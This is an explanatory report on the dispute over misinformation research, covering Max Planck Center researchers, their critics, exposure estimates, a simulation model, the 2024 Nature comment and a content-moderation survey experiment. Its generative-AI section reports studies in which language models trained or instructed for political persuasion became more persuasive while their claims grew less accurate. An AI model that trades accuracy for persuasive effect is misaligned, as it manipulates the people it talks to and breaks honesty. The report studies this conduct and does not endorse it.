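# Max Planck Center for Adaptive Rationality researchers and the dispute over misinformation research

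## The Center's researchers, their co-authors and their critics

The Center for Adaptive Rationality ("the Center") belongs to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Its staff study how people make decisions when knowledge, time and attention are limited. As part of that work, they study the false and misleading material people meet online, how it affects them, and what governments, platforms and schools might do about it. The staff often write with Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, who also publishes on the subject without them.

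Other researchers think the field has overstated the problem. Some say that most people see little misinformation online, and others say that belief in it mostly follows from attitudes people already hold. Another objection is about free speech, because someone has to decide what is false before anyone can label or remove it.

The dispute over misinformation research grew as the field did. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) counted 118 academic papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their database records, and 3,380 from 2023. Before 2016, the best-established research under that name was about memory. Psychologists gave people misleading details after an event and observed how their recollections changed. Most of the later work is about social media.

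### What the words mean

Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whatever the spreader's intention. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intention to deceive. Some researchers reserve "misinformation" for honest error and add a third term, "malinformation", for true material shared to do harm, such as leaked private data. Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky (2023), in *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making*, describe that scheme but doubt that it works in practice, because intent is hard to infer from a post and a falsehood can do the same damage whether or not its author believed it. They would have policy focus on measurable conduct, such as networks of fake accounts or the repeated sharing of falsehoods.

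Exposure is how much misinformation a person sees, usually given as a share of all content. Nobody can check every post, so many studies instead count content from untrustworthy sources, meaning pages, accounts or websites that have repeatedly published falsehoods. Researchers sort the sources using scores such as those from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites out of 100 on nine journalistic criteria. This method is practical but crude, because it misses misleading stories in respectable newspapers and counts true stories on untrustworthy websites as misinformation.

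Two teams can both measure correctly and still disagree about the size of the misinformation problem if they count different things as misinformation. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, compare two well-known results. Researchers who counted only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites found that the average user sees very little misinformation, while those who included hyperpartisan content, some of it from mainstream outlets, found much larger effects.

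In this report, content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote posts or to suspend accounts. Prebunking, or inoculation, means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it.

### The Center's staff and Lewandowsky

Ralph Hertwig directs the Center, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. According to her staff page, Anastasia Kozyreva has a doctorate in philosophy from Heidelberg, joined the Center in 2017 and has led its research area on online environments since 2023. Stefan Herzog listed the Center as his affiliation in *Boosting* (2024), a review he wrote with Hertwig.

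Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a physicist by training, worked at the institute when the main papers appeared. He now leads a junior research group at the Technical University of Dresden, according to SynoSys' *Philipp Lorenz-Spreen* page. He also seems to have kept his role at the institute in Berlin, since MIDEM's *The complexity of platform power*, the notice for a talk he gave in June 2026, describes him as still doing research there.

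Lewandowsky is not on the Center's staff, but he has co-written papers and shared funding with its researchers. The 2023 policy paper lists his affiliations as the universities of Bristol, Western Australia and Potsdam. The Volkswagen Foundation funded him, Hertwig and Herzog for a joint project on individual autonomy and democratic debate online. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cognition in Online Environments* page lists the project as running from 2021 to 2025. He and the Center's four researchers also share an EU grant on social media and democracy, and he has his own European Research Council grant.

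His name is on so many papers that readers can easily mistake all of them for the Center's work. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists the output of his own grant under *Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe*. Center staff co-wrote several of the entries, including the 2023 policy paper, a survey experiment on content moderation (first author Kozyreva), and a systematic review of digital media and democracy (first author Lorenz-Spreen).

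The Center's researchers, including Kozyreva, Hertwig, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, did not sign the best-known polemic on the list, "Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think," a June 2024 comment in *Nature* defending the fight against misinformation. Ullrich Ecker, who is named first, wrote it with Lewandowsky, John Cook, Naomi Oreskes, Li Qian Tay, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, so it is not a statement by the Center. The same seven also wrote "Why misinformation must not be ignored" for *American Psychologist*.

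Four of the seven (Ecker, Lewandowsky, Cook and van der Linden) also co-authored the 2024 toolbox of interventions described below, the Center's largest joint project.

### What the Center's staff recommend

Kozyreva and colleagues wrote the 2023 policy paper with European lawmakers in mind. Laura Smillie, the second author, works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers accept that a democracy can tolerate some rumor and lying. They worry about a few beliefs that nearly everyone has to share, such as that elections are fair and that a party that loses one election may win the next. If enough people stop believing that, losers have little reason to accept defeat.

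Most of the estimates they collect put political misinformation at between 0.15% and 6% of the news people consume, and they do not claim that exposure is high. To show how much platforms differ, they cite a study led by Sacha Altay, one of the most active critics of misinformation research, which found that in 2020 untrustworthy outlets received 2.28% of web traffic to news outlets but 13.97% of Facebook engagement with news outlets. The two camps were therefore partly using the same data on exposure and engagement.

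They judge the evidence sufficient to suggest that misinformation changes attitudes and behavior, though they call the nature of these effects ambiguous and dependent on culture. One of their examples is an experiment in which misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19 by more than 6 percentage points compared with factual information. The experiment shows an effect on stated intentions, but it is weaker evidence about how many people went unvaccinated.

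Much of their case for acting is that even a small risk deserves attention if the damage could be severe, and that the less certain the estimates of harm, the more attention the issue might deserve. They borrow this reasoning from climate policy. It works well when acting has few drawbacks compared with the worst outcome, which is plausible for a lesson in checking sources but less so for deleting posts, because wrongly deleting speech is also a harm of uncertain size. The authors recognize this problem. They warn that automated detection will remove acceptable posts, note that authoritarian governments use "fake news" laws against their opponents, and want any restriction to be proportionate to the harm.

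Their practical advice centers on the EU's strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement of 2022 with 34 signatories and 44 commitments. Its measures differ a good deal in what they do to speech:

- Fact-check labels, information panels and ratings of sources add information.
- Prompts and forwarding obstacles in messaging apps slow sharing.
- Cutting off advertising money leaves posts where they are but makes falsehood less profitable. One estimate in the paper puts advertising on disinformation sites at $235 million a year.
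- Changes to recommendation systems range from demoting harmful falsehoods to prohibiting them, and prohibition does remove speech.

Kozyreva and colleagues think the Code's section on empowering users has the best support from cognitive science. None of the largest platforms fully adopted that section's commitment to show users how trustworthy a source is.

*Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 81 scientific papers and sorted the user-centered measures into nine types. The article has thirty authors, five of them from the institute.

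| Measure | What happens | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | A message asks users to consider whether a post is true before they share it | Slows sharing |
| Friction | Users meet a small obstacle, such as having to open an article before passing it on | Slows sharing |
| Social norms | Users learn that most people do not share false information | Adds information; discourages sharing |
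| Inoculation | People see a weakened version of a misleading argument in advance | Adds information |
| Lateral reading and verification | People learn to check a claim or source against other sources | Adds a skill |
| Media-literacy tips | People get advice on judging what they read | Adds information |
| Debunking and rebuttals | A correction explains what is wrong with a claim | Adds information |
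| Warning and fact-checking labels | A notice marks a post as false or doubtful | Adds information; may discourage sharing |
| Source-credibility labels | A rating appears beside a news source | Adds information |

None of the nine removes a post. Labels are still a form of content moderation, because someone has to decide which posts get one. They can also mislead readers. The 2023 policy paper cites an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

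The toolbox does not compare how effective the measures are or assess how easily they could be put into practice, as The Communication Initiative points out in its *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation* summary. Few of the studies tested whether effects last, and for many types of measure, most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Some of the co-authors, including Lewandowsky and van der Linden, disclosed research funding from Google's Jigsaw unit, while the Center's staff declared no competing interests.

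The Max Planck Institute for Human Development promoted the toolbox partly on free-speech grounds. Its notice *Empowering Individuals* (2024) presents the toolbox as an alternative to moderation and downranking, which "raise free speech concerns", but later lists stronger content moderation among the measures that are "also essential". The two positions are compatible, since a person can want both better-equipped readers and stricter platforms. Quoting only the first passage makes the Center sound less supportive of moderation than it is.

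### The critics

Altay, whose full surname is Yesilaltay, studies misinformation and news with surveys and experiments. According to Altay's *Curriculum Vitae*, Altay earned a doctorate under Hugo Mercier at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, spent two years at Oxford's Reuters Institute, and has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich since 2023. Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the CNRS, the French national research organization, and is known for arguing that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. Alberto Acerbi, at the University of Trento, studies cultural evolution, or how ideas and habits spread through populations. Manon Berriche is a sociologist who trained at Sciences Po in Paris. They call claims about misinformation that are stronger than the evidence "alarmism."

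Björn Meder, Zoë Adams, Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis wrote one of the sceptical papers in 2023. Meder was affiliated with a research group other than the Center at the same Max Planck institute in Berlin. Neither the paper nor the *Nature* comment is a statement by the Center.

The critics also work in the field. Altay has published on health misinformation with Philipp Schmid, who co-wrote the toolbox, and in 2022 he presented his doubts about interventions to a research group at Lewandowsky's university.

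### From 2022 to 2026

In a 2022 research note, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier asked whether effort should go into fighting misinformation or into getting people to accept reliable news. Most of the main texts came out over the next two years. The Center's content moderation experiment appeared early in 2023 and the policy paper that July. Also that year, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi published "Misinformation on Misinformation", a critique of the field's concepts and methods, and Meder and his co-authors questioned whether misinformation causes the harms blamed on it.

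The toolbox followed on 13 May 2024, and the *Nature* comment on 6 June. A few pages after the comment, *Nature* printed an article from the other side of the dispute, "Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation", by Ceren Budak and colleagues. *American Psychologist* published the seven authors' article the same year. Altay and Mercier answered that article in 2026 with a commentary, "Misinformation is a symptom". The title refers to what later sections call the symptom view, that distrust and polarization produce both belief in misinformation and the behavior blamed on it.

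Center staff took a position on that question in April 2026, with co-authors who would have seemed unlikely two years earlier. Lewandowsky and Mario Scharfbillig of the Joint Research Centre led *Fractured Reality*, a report on Europe's information space whose twelve authors include Kozyreva, Hertwig, Lorenz-Spreen and Altay. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) call misinformation and disinformation "simultaneously causes, mediators and symptoms" of harm, and name inequality, insecurity and distrust of institutions among the conditions that drive people towards alternative sources. They estimate that misinformation and disinformation make up roughly 1% to 10% of the news and civic content people consume online, and 10% to 30% on contentious topics such as climate or the war in Ukraine.

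The emphasis had also moved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's notice, *Fractured Reality* (2026), presents the loss of a shared reality as the wider danger and traces it to platforms that earn money from attention. The report still recommends accuracy prompts, media literacy and better fact-checking, but predicts that none of these will suffice while that business model lasts. It has twelve signatories and states what all of them could accept, which may be less than any of them would say alone. Altay published his reply with Mercier the same year.

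## The critics' case that the alarm is overstated

Altay, Berriche and Acerbi make the broadest version of the critics' case in a 2023 article. They list six common beliefs about misinformation that they think the evidence does not support. Three concern how common misinformation is and how it spreads, and the other three concern how people respond to it.

### Six misconceptions

Altay and co-authors first dispute the belief that misinformation is just a social media problem. They think it looks that way because social media is convenient to study. In May 2022 they found 578 papers on Google Scholar with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title, and seven with "fake news" and "television". Yet American cable channels showed Donald Trump's tweets for a total of 32 hours in the last year of his first term. This is a fair criticism of the field, but it also weakens the critics' own case,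 because low counts online are poor evidence about the total if television and politicians spread a lot of misinformation that few researchers count.

The critics also dispute the belief that the internet is rife with misinformation. In the roughly fourteen weeks before the 2016 US election, the top twenty fake news stories on Facebook drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments. If each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had shared, reacted or commented just once a week, those nine million would have been 0.042% of the total. By the estimates Altay and co-authors cite, misinformation makes up 0.15% of the American media diet and 0.16% of the time French people spend online. Those figures are so small partly because news of any kind accounts for only 14% of the American media diet and 3% of French time online. As a share of news alone, the same estimates put misinformation at roughly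 1% in the US and 5% in France.

The third belief, that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, goes back to a 2018 article in *Science* by Vosoughi and colleagues, who found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They compared only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which leaves out most ordinary news, such as royal weddings and World Cup photographs. Altay and co-authors accept the result for contested stories but object to the headlines that applied it to all news.

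The remaining three beliefs are about the audience. People do not believe everything they see online, and they share things to joke, to vent or to show which side they are on, so share counts are a bad measure of belief.

Polls also overstate how many people are misinformed. Luskin and colleagues found that more than 90% of 180 media surveys offered no explicit "don't know" option. In their own test, 25% of answers were wrong when they omitted that option and encouraged guessing, compared with 16% otherwise. Only 5% of people were both wrong and confident. Rare behavior is even harder to survey. In a survey early in the pandemic, 4% of Americans reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach. Other researchers repeated the survey and traced such answers to careless or joking respondents, some of whom also reported having recently had a fatal heart attack.

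The last belief is that misinformation strongly influences behavior. Altay and co-authors reply that people mostly consume falsehoods that suit them. Their best example is a study that surveyed the same Americans before and after the rumor that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Belief in the rumor rose, almost entirely among people already inclined to dislike Obama, but the rumor had no measurable effect on intentions to vote for him. One rumor about a famous politician cannot settle the general question. Voters had many other reasons to like or dislike Obama, whereas a parent who hears a false claim about an unfamiliar vaccine may have little other information.

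### Who sees most of it

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed a wider set of exposure studies and also found that average exposure was low. Around the 2016 election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Between 2017 and 2021, untrustworthy websites received 0.1% to 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans, however, guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

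Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees. During the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In a study covering 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

Budak and colleagues think most of these heavy consumers go looking for such material. On YouTube, only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. David Rothschild, a co-author and economist at Microsoft Research, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are very rare. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, the usual algorithmic feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. That last result is less secure than it looked,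 because other scientists have criticized Meta, which owns both platforms, for not making clear that it had changed its standard algorithm during the 2020 experiments, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field’s Dilemmas* (2024).

Misinformation can still do harm, and Budak and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They think the risk is greatest among the few people who consume the most of it, and they want platforms held accountable for serving it to them. Nyhan's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that Democrats were holding children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Millions of people came across it and one man turned up with a rifle, which a study of average effects would miss.

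The exposure figures also come almost entirely from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, only 13% of them on content from outside the United States. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher in countries where platforms make less effort and reliable news is scarce.

### A model that favors reliable news

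If misinformation is rare, further effort might do more good elsewhere than in fighting it. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) tested this idea with a simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* A thousand simulated people come across news items, of which 5% are misinformation and the rest reliable. They accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the false ones, rates taken from experiments with true and fake news. The quality of the information environment is measured as the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of false items they accept, divided by the total number of items and expressed as a percentage.

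The main result needs only arithmetic. At the start, the score is

0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.57 − 0.015 = 0.555, or 55.5%.

If a campaign ended all belief in false items, the 0.015 would disappear and the score would rise to 57%. Getting people to accept 61.6% of reliable news instead of 60% would produce the same gain, since the required increase is 0.015 / 0.95, or about 0.016.

The published figure is lower still, at about one percentage point, probably because the simulation draws each person's acceptance rate from a bell curve cut off at zero. Even when the curve is centered at zero, the average person accepts about 8% of false items, so the campaign is imperfect and a rise of about 1.2 points matches it. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

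Acerbi and colleagues found that a small gain in acceptance of reliable news did more good than ending belief in misinformation, and they tested this result under assumptions that made misinformation a bigger problem. When they assumed that people started out accepting 90% of misinformation, a rise of four percentage points in acceptance of reliable news was still enough. The result also held when they assumed that each accepted falsehood reduced trust in reliable news, even when that effect was a hundred times as strong as the reverse one.

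But they did not vary how much each item matters. The score adds one for believing a true report of a football result and subtracts one for believing a false report that a vaccine causes infertility. If each false item instead does ten times as much harm as a true item does good, the perfect campaign gains 10 × 0.015 = 0.15, and the matching rise in acceptance of reliable news is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16 points. Acceptance would then have to rise from 60% to 76%, rather than to the 61.6% needed when all items count equally. If a false item counts more than about 25 times as much as a true one, even universal acceptance of reliable news would not match the campaign.

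Acerbi and colleagues anticipate this objection and give two answers. One is that each false item could have a true one that counters it, so a very harmful falsehood implies an equally valuable correction. This helps their case, but less than it might seem. If each false item has one correction that also counts ten times, and the other 90% of items count once, the matching rise is 0.15 / 1.4, or about 11 percentage points.

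Their other answer is that even alarming misinformation seems to have minimal effects. If that is true, the equal weights are reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test this claim about harm. Anyone who thinks a few falsehoods do enormous damage therefore has no reason to accept the model's conclusion, though it will persuade people who already think misinformation does little damage.

The model also leaves out how hard each task is. Acerbi and colleagues compare hypothetical campaigns, and the evidence they collect on real ones is mixed. In several studies, news seemed more credible when a box explained who had reported the story and how. Credibility labels on sources improved the news diets of the tenth of people whose diets were worst, but often had no effect overall.

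The model is more useful as a warning about side effects. With equal weights, a campaign that makes people 1.6 points more sceptical of reliable news cancels out everything it could gain by ending belief in false news. That is a good reason to test every intervention on true items as well as false ones. Acerbi and colleagues want additional effort to go to reliable news, without dismantling the existing efforts they credit with keeping misinformation rare.

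### What counts as misinformation

The model's 5% figure counts content from untrustworthy sources. In *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, which none of the Center's staff co-wrote, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) argue that such counts miss much of the problem. They agree that obvious fake news is a small part of the average Western information diet. But people can also mislead with true facts by selecting them, slanting them or removing the context. Much of this material comes from politicians and news organizations that nobody lists as untrustworthy.

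People are also more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. Several sources can contribute to the same false story, and someone can pick up the gist from a friend or a mainstream news bulletin without seeing the original. A researcher who counts visits to dubious websites would record no exposure for that person.

Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge and a co-author of the *Nature* comment, made a similar argument against Mercier in an Undark podcast debate, *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* Both sides accepted an estimate of 1% to 5% for fake news. Van der Linden said that if misleading content is included, the share might be 20% or 30% of what people see in their feeds, based on a study of health information, and up to 25% of political images on Facebook.

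The 2022 model's result depends heavily on how misinformation is defined. If 25% of items are misleading and people still accept 30% of them, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 10 points, rather than 1.6, to match the benefit of eliminating acceptance of misinformation, even with equal weights. This calculation is only an illustration, because a figure for health posts or political images cannot be applied to all news.

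Van der Linden also thinks total exposure may be much higher than current estimates, because nobody can add it up across platforms, television and conversation. When the host asked why it could not be lower, he pointed to the companies' reluctance to share their data. That reluctance is a good reason to be uncertain, but it is weak evidence that exposure is high.

A news story from January 2021 shows how hard it is to decide what counts as misinformation. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. The report was accurate and made clear that nobody had established a link. More than 54 million Americans saw it on Facebook, though many of them probably saw only the headline. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the American Psychological Association uses the story as a prime example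 of health misinformation, while Nyhan thinks calling it misinformation is unhelpful.

Specialists in general are just as divided. Altay, Berriche and colleagues questioned 150 academics, mostly from richer countries, for *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023). Large majorities counted pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) as misinformation and excluded satire. Answers about slanted material depended heavily on the respondent's discipline.

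| Statement | Psychologists who agree | Political scientists who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda is misinformation | 72% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines are misinformation | 64% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines are misinformation | 54% | 22% |
| Misinformation played a decisive role in the 2016 US election | 54% | 14% |

Altay, Berriche and colleagues checked whether psychologists worry more because they define misinformation more broadly, and found the evidence inconclusive.

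For vaccines, the wider definition seems to support the concern without making the problem impossible to measure. In a 2024 study described in the Pulitzer Center article, Jennifer Allen and colleagues measured how much different headlines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated and combined that with how many Facebook users saw each one. Outright falsehoods often did more damage per view, but misleading headlines from reputable outlets did far more in total because so many more people saw them. The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without those articles. They inferred this number from stated intentions and did not observe it directly, but it is large, and a count of untrustworthy sources would miss these articles entirely.

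This result is a problem for both camps. Labels on dubious websites would do nothing about a misleading *Chicago Tribune* headline. The critics' remedy of raising trust in established newspapers would also raise trust in their misleading headlines, and the 2022 model counts the *Tribune* story as reliable news.

The wide definition can't yet be used to estimate how much misinformation there is overall, because researchers disagree on what to include. Allen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing one topic and one outcome and measuring the effect of each headline, regardless of how it was labelled. The critics do not object to this kind of research. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi themselves urged the field to move on from fake news to subtler forms of misinformation, and 81% of the surveyed experts agreed.

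### Generative AI

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) applied the critics' reasoning to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. They argued that using it to produce more misinformation would change little, because demand limits how much misinformation people consume and anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty.

They were not very worried about better fakes either. They reasoned that because reliable news is so much more common, AI would do more harm than good only if it improved the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. That range comes from the 2022 note and depends on the same assumption that every item matters equally.

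Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet*, returned to the question after the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted disaster had not happened, mainly because it is hard to persuade large numbers of people of anything. In one experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

The critics seem to have been right about the 2024 elections. AI was used in some campaigns, and up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting. But Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the free-speech group The Future of Free Speech, reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in the elections it studied, including those in Britain and France.

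Simon and Altay's claims about persuasion have held up less well. They accepted that conversations with chatbots can change minds, but thought chatbots were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports evidence against this view. Simon and Altay also tentatively suggested that chatbots persuade by supplying facts and so might do better when the evidence supports their position.

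Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked by getting the models to give more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

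The same experiments also support the critics on personalized messages, which had been one of the main fears about AI and elections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization mattered less than training and instructions.

The critics' best remaining argument is that voters may have little exposure to persuasive chatbots outside experiments. The studies Simon and Altay reviewed paid people to talk to a chatbot, but voters at home can close the chat. Campaigns still have to pay to reach people, and in 2025 no AI company had announced plans to let parties deliver targeted messages through its chatbot.

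That barrier could weaken as more people choose to get news from chatbots. In the surveys Simon and Altay cite, the share who did so rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. The 2023 argument about demand also doesn't fit this case well, because it concerned false articles that people have to seek out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate could get a misleading answer without looking for misinformation.

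Lewandowsky's and van der Linden's groups do not seem to have answered the critics directly on generative AI. The replies have come from people who work on elections and security. In mid-2024, Just Security's *Don’t Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned against a false sense of security. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024, but they do not think one quiet year shows that the situation is stable. The persuasion experiments give that warning more weight than it had in 2024, though it is still unknown how many voters will ever have conversations like those in the experiments.

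## The 2024 Nature comment, content moderation and free speech

In a June 2024 *Nature* comment, Ecker, Lewandowsky and five co-authors argued against scholars who had called concern about misinformation a moral panic. They wanted researchers and governments to accept that the problem is serious, that it is often right to classify information as false or misleading, and that countermeasures can respect democratic principles, including freedom of expression.

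### The comment's three claims

Ecker and colleagues support their claim that misinformation is a serious problem mostly by citing other work. In one sentence with three references, they state that people believe false claims more after hearing them repeatedly, that such claims can measurably affect attitudes and behavior, and that corrections only partly work. They accuse the critics of reading the evidence selectively but do not discuss the critics' main evidence, the figures showing low exposure to misinformation.

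The 2024 Nature comment cites a hoax from shortly before Spain's July 2023 election, in which foreign impostors copied the website of Madrid's regional government and falsely announced that terrorists planned to attack polling stations. It also cites a survey from that month in which almost 40% of Americans and almost 70% of Republicans denied that the 2020 presidential election was legitimate. The survey shows that this false belief is common, but not how much of it came from misinformation online and how much from disliking the winner.

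The 2024 Nature comment uses examples rather than citations to argue that some claims can be clearly classified as true or false: the Holocaust happened, COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, and there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 US election. It grants that truth often comes in degrees and that some claims cannot be settled, but argues that clear cases can still be classified. It adds that courts, public inquiries and investigative journalists also establish facts outside science.

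Their fullest argument is that democracy depends on open debate and that deceiving the public damages that debate. They conclude that giving people evidence and teaching them to spot manipulation helps them decide for themselves. They add that people have a right to accurate information about the risks they face, such as those from tobacco or climate change.

Ecker and colleagues also write that unfounded criticism of misinformation researchers provides "intellectual cover for disinformers", and they compare the argument that it is too early to act with the delaying campaigns of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They name no disinformer who has used a scholar's criticism in this way. Political advocates do use such criticism. For example, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relies heavily on the 2023 article by Altay, Berriche and Acerbi in a paper against government action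 on misinformation. But arguing for free speech is not disinformation, and a finding does not become false because someone finds it useful. The tobacco comparison is also unfair to the academic critics, because tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer while they denied it, and Ecker and colleagues offer no evidence that the critics disbelieve what they write.

### Who can say that a claim is false?

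Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that the field has no reliable method for telling true claims from false ones. Researchers often rely on their own judgment or on fact-checkers, who sometimes disagree with one another. Scientific consensus can change, and experts may agree because they share a bias. If researchers mostly pick claims they dislike, a finding that conservatives believe more misinformation may show only that conservatives believe things researchers dislike.

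Uscinski and colleagues advise researchers to describe what they measured, for example by calling a claim "disputed by fact-checkers" instead of "false", and to study expert consensuses that the researchers themselves doubt. This advice is modest and would take the field little effort to follow. But Uscinski and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. People can believe something the evidence plainly refutes because they have never seen the evidence or do not trust the people who collected it.

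The objection is also a problem for other critics. The Cato Institute argues that most talk of misinformation is subjective, but it also cites an estimate that misinformation makes up 0.15% of the American media diet as evidence that the problem is small. That estimate relies on someone's sorting of sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy, so it is weaker evidence the more subjective that sorting is.

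Lewandowsky and colleagues gave a longer answer in "Liars know they are lying" (2024), which they wrote without the Center's staff. One way to avoid relying on a fact-checker's opinion is to find evidence that the speaker knew the claim was false:

- Tobacco companies knew of the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s and 1960s, as their internal documents show, and went on disputing it in public.
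- Rudy Giuliani, one of Donald Trump's lead lawyers, publicly called the 2020 election "an absolute fraud". Ten days later he told a federal judge, "This is not a fraud case."
- Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit. Internal messages had shown that senior executives and hosts did not believe the fraud claims the network was broadcasting.

These cases are hard to explain as honest disagreement. Lewandowsky and colleagues also cite software that sorted Trump's tweets into true and false with more than 90% accuracy, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers who built it used fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts those verdicts. A difference in wording between the true and false tweets also does not prove an intention to deceive.

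Another of their answers better addresses the worry about biased experts. In several studies, ordinary people's combined ratings of news sources or claims came close to professionals' judgments. One study found that notes on COVID-19 vaccines written by users of X, formerly Twitter, were 97% accurate. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn that the crowd has to be politically balanced, which is difficult when volunteers choose what to check.

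Many cases can't be settled with documents showing that someone lied. Most people who pass on a false claim probably believe it, so proof that Giuliani knew his claims were false isn't evidence that people who repeated them were lying. Such documents also tend to emerge too late for moderators, who may have to decide within hours. Dominion's lawyers obtained the Fox messages through a lawsuit long after the election. The method also doesn't help much with accurate reports that mislead, such as the *Chicago Tribune* vaccine story.

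Researchers can also be wrong about intent. In 2017 the organizers of Hamilton 68, a website that tracked disinformation, claimed that more than 600 Twitter accounts were linked to Russian influence operations. Twitter's employees reviewed the accounts and found them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to the Cato Institute.

Lewandowsky and colleagues themselves exclude disputes in which both sides have good evidence. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it biased because, among people who did not reoffend, it had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect prediction can be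 fair in both senses. The dispute is therefore about which kind of fairness matters more, and it would be a mistake to call either side's case misinformation.

### The experiment on removing posts

Whether a platform should delete a post is a separate question from whether the post is false. To study deletion, the Center's researchers and Lewandowsky asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators in a survey experiment from October to December 2021 (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023, *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*).

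Each respondent judged 16 invented cases, four each on denial of the Holocaust, the 2020 election result, vaccine safety and climate change. For each case, they chose whether to remove the posts, and then whether to leave the account alone, issue a warning, or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely.

The researchers used a conjoint design, in which they randomly varied several features of each case: the topic, the person who posted, the person's party, the number of followers, whether the posts were misleading or completely false, whether it was a first or repeated offense, and what happened as a result. Because the features were assigned at random, cases with repeat offenders are similar, on average, to cases with first offenders in every other respect, so any difference in how often people removed the posts can be attributed to the repeated offense.

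| Topic of the posts | Respondents removed the posts | Respondents suspended the account |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 66% | 44% |
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |

Changing the posts' consequences from none to severe, such as deaths, raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points and the chance of suspension by 19. In the election cases, a violent demonstration with five deaths made a difference compared with no consequences, but a peaceful one did not. A repeated offense added 4 points to the chance of removal but 17 to the chance of suspension. It made little difference who had posted, or whether the posts were misleading or completely false.

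Only a small minority of Democrats chose to leave the posts up. Republicans were almost evenly split on three of the topics, and most chose to leave climate change denial up. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which a majority in every party group chose removal.

Republicans chose to remove posts less often than Democrats even when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at people with accurate beliefs about a topic. Differences in belief therefore don't fully explain the gap, though they were large. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, compared with 84% of Democrats. Neither group was harsher on accounts from the other party. The gap seems to come largely from how people weigh free speech against harm, but the comparison among people with accurate beliefs is only correlational.

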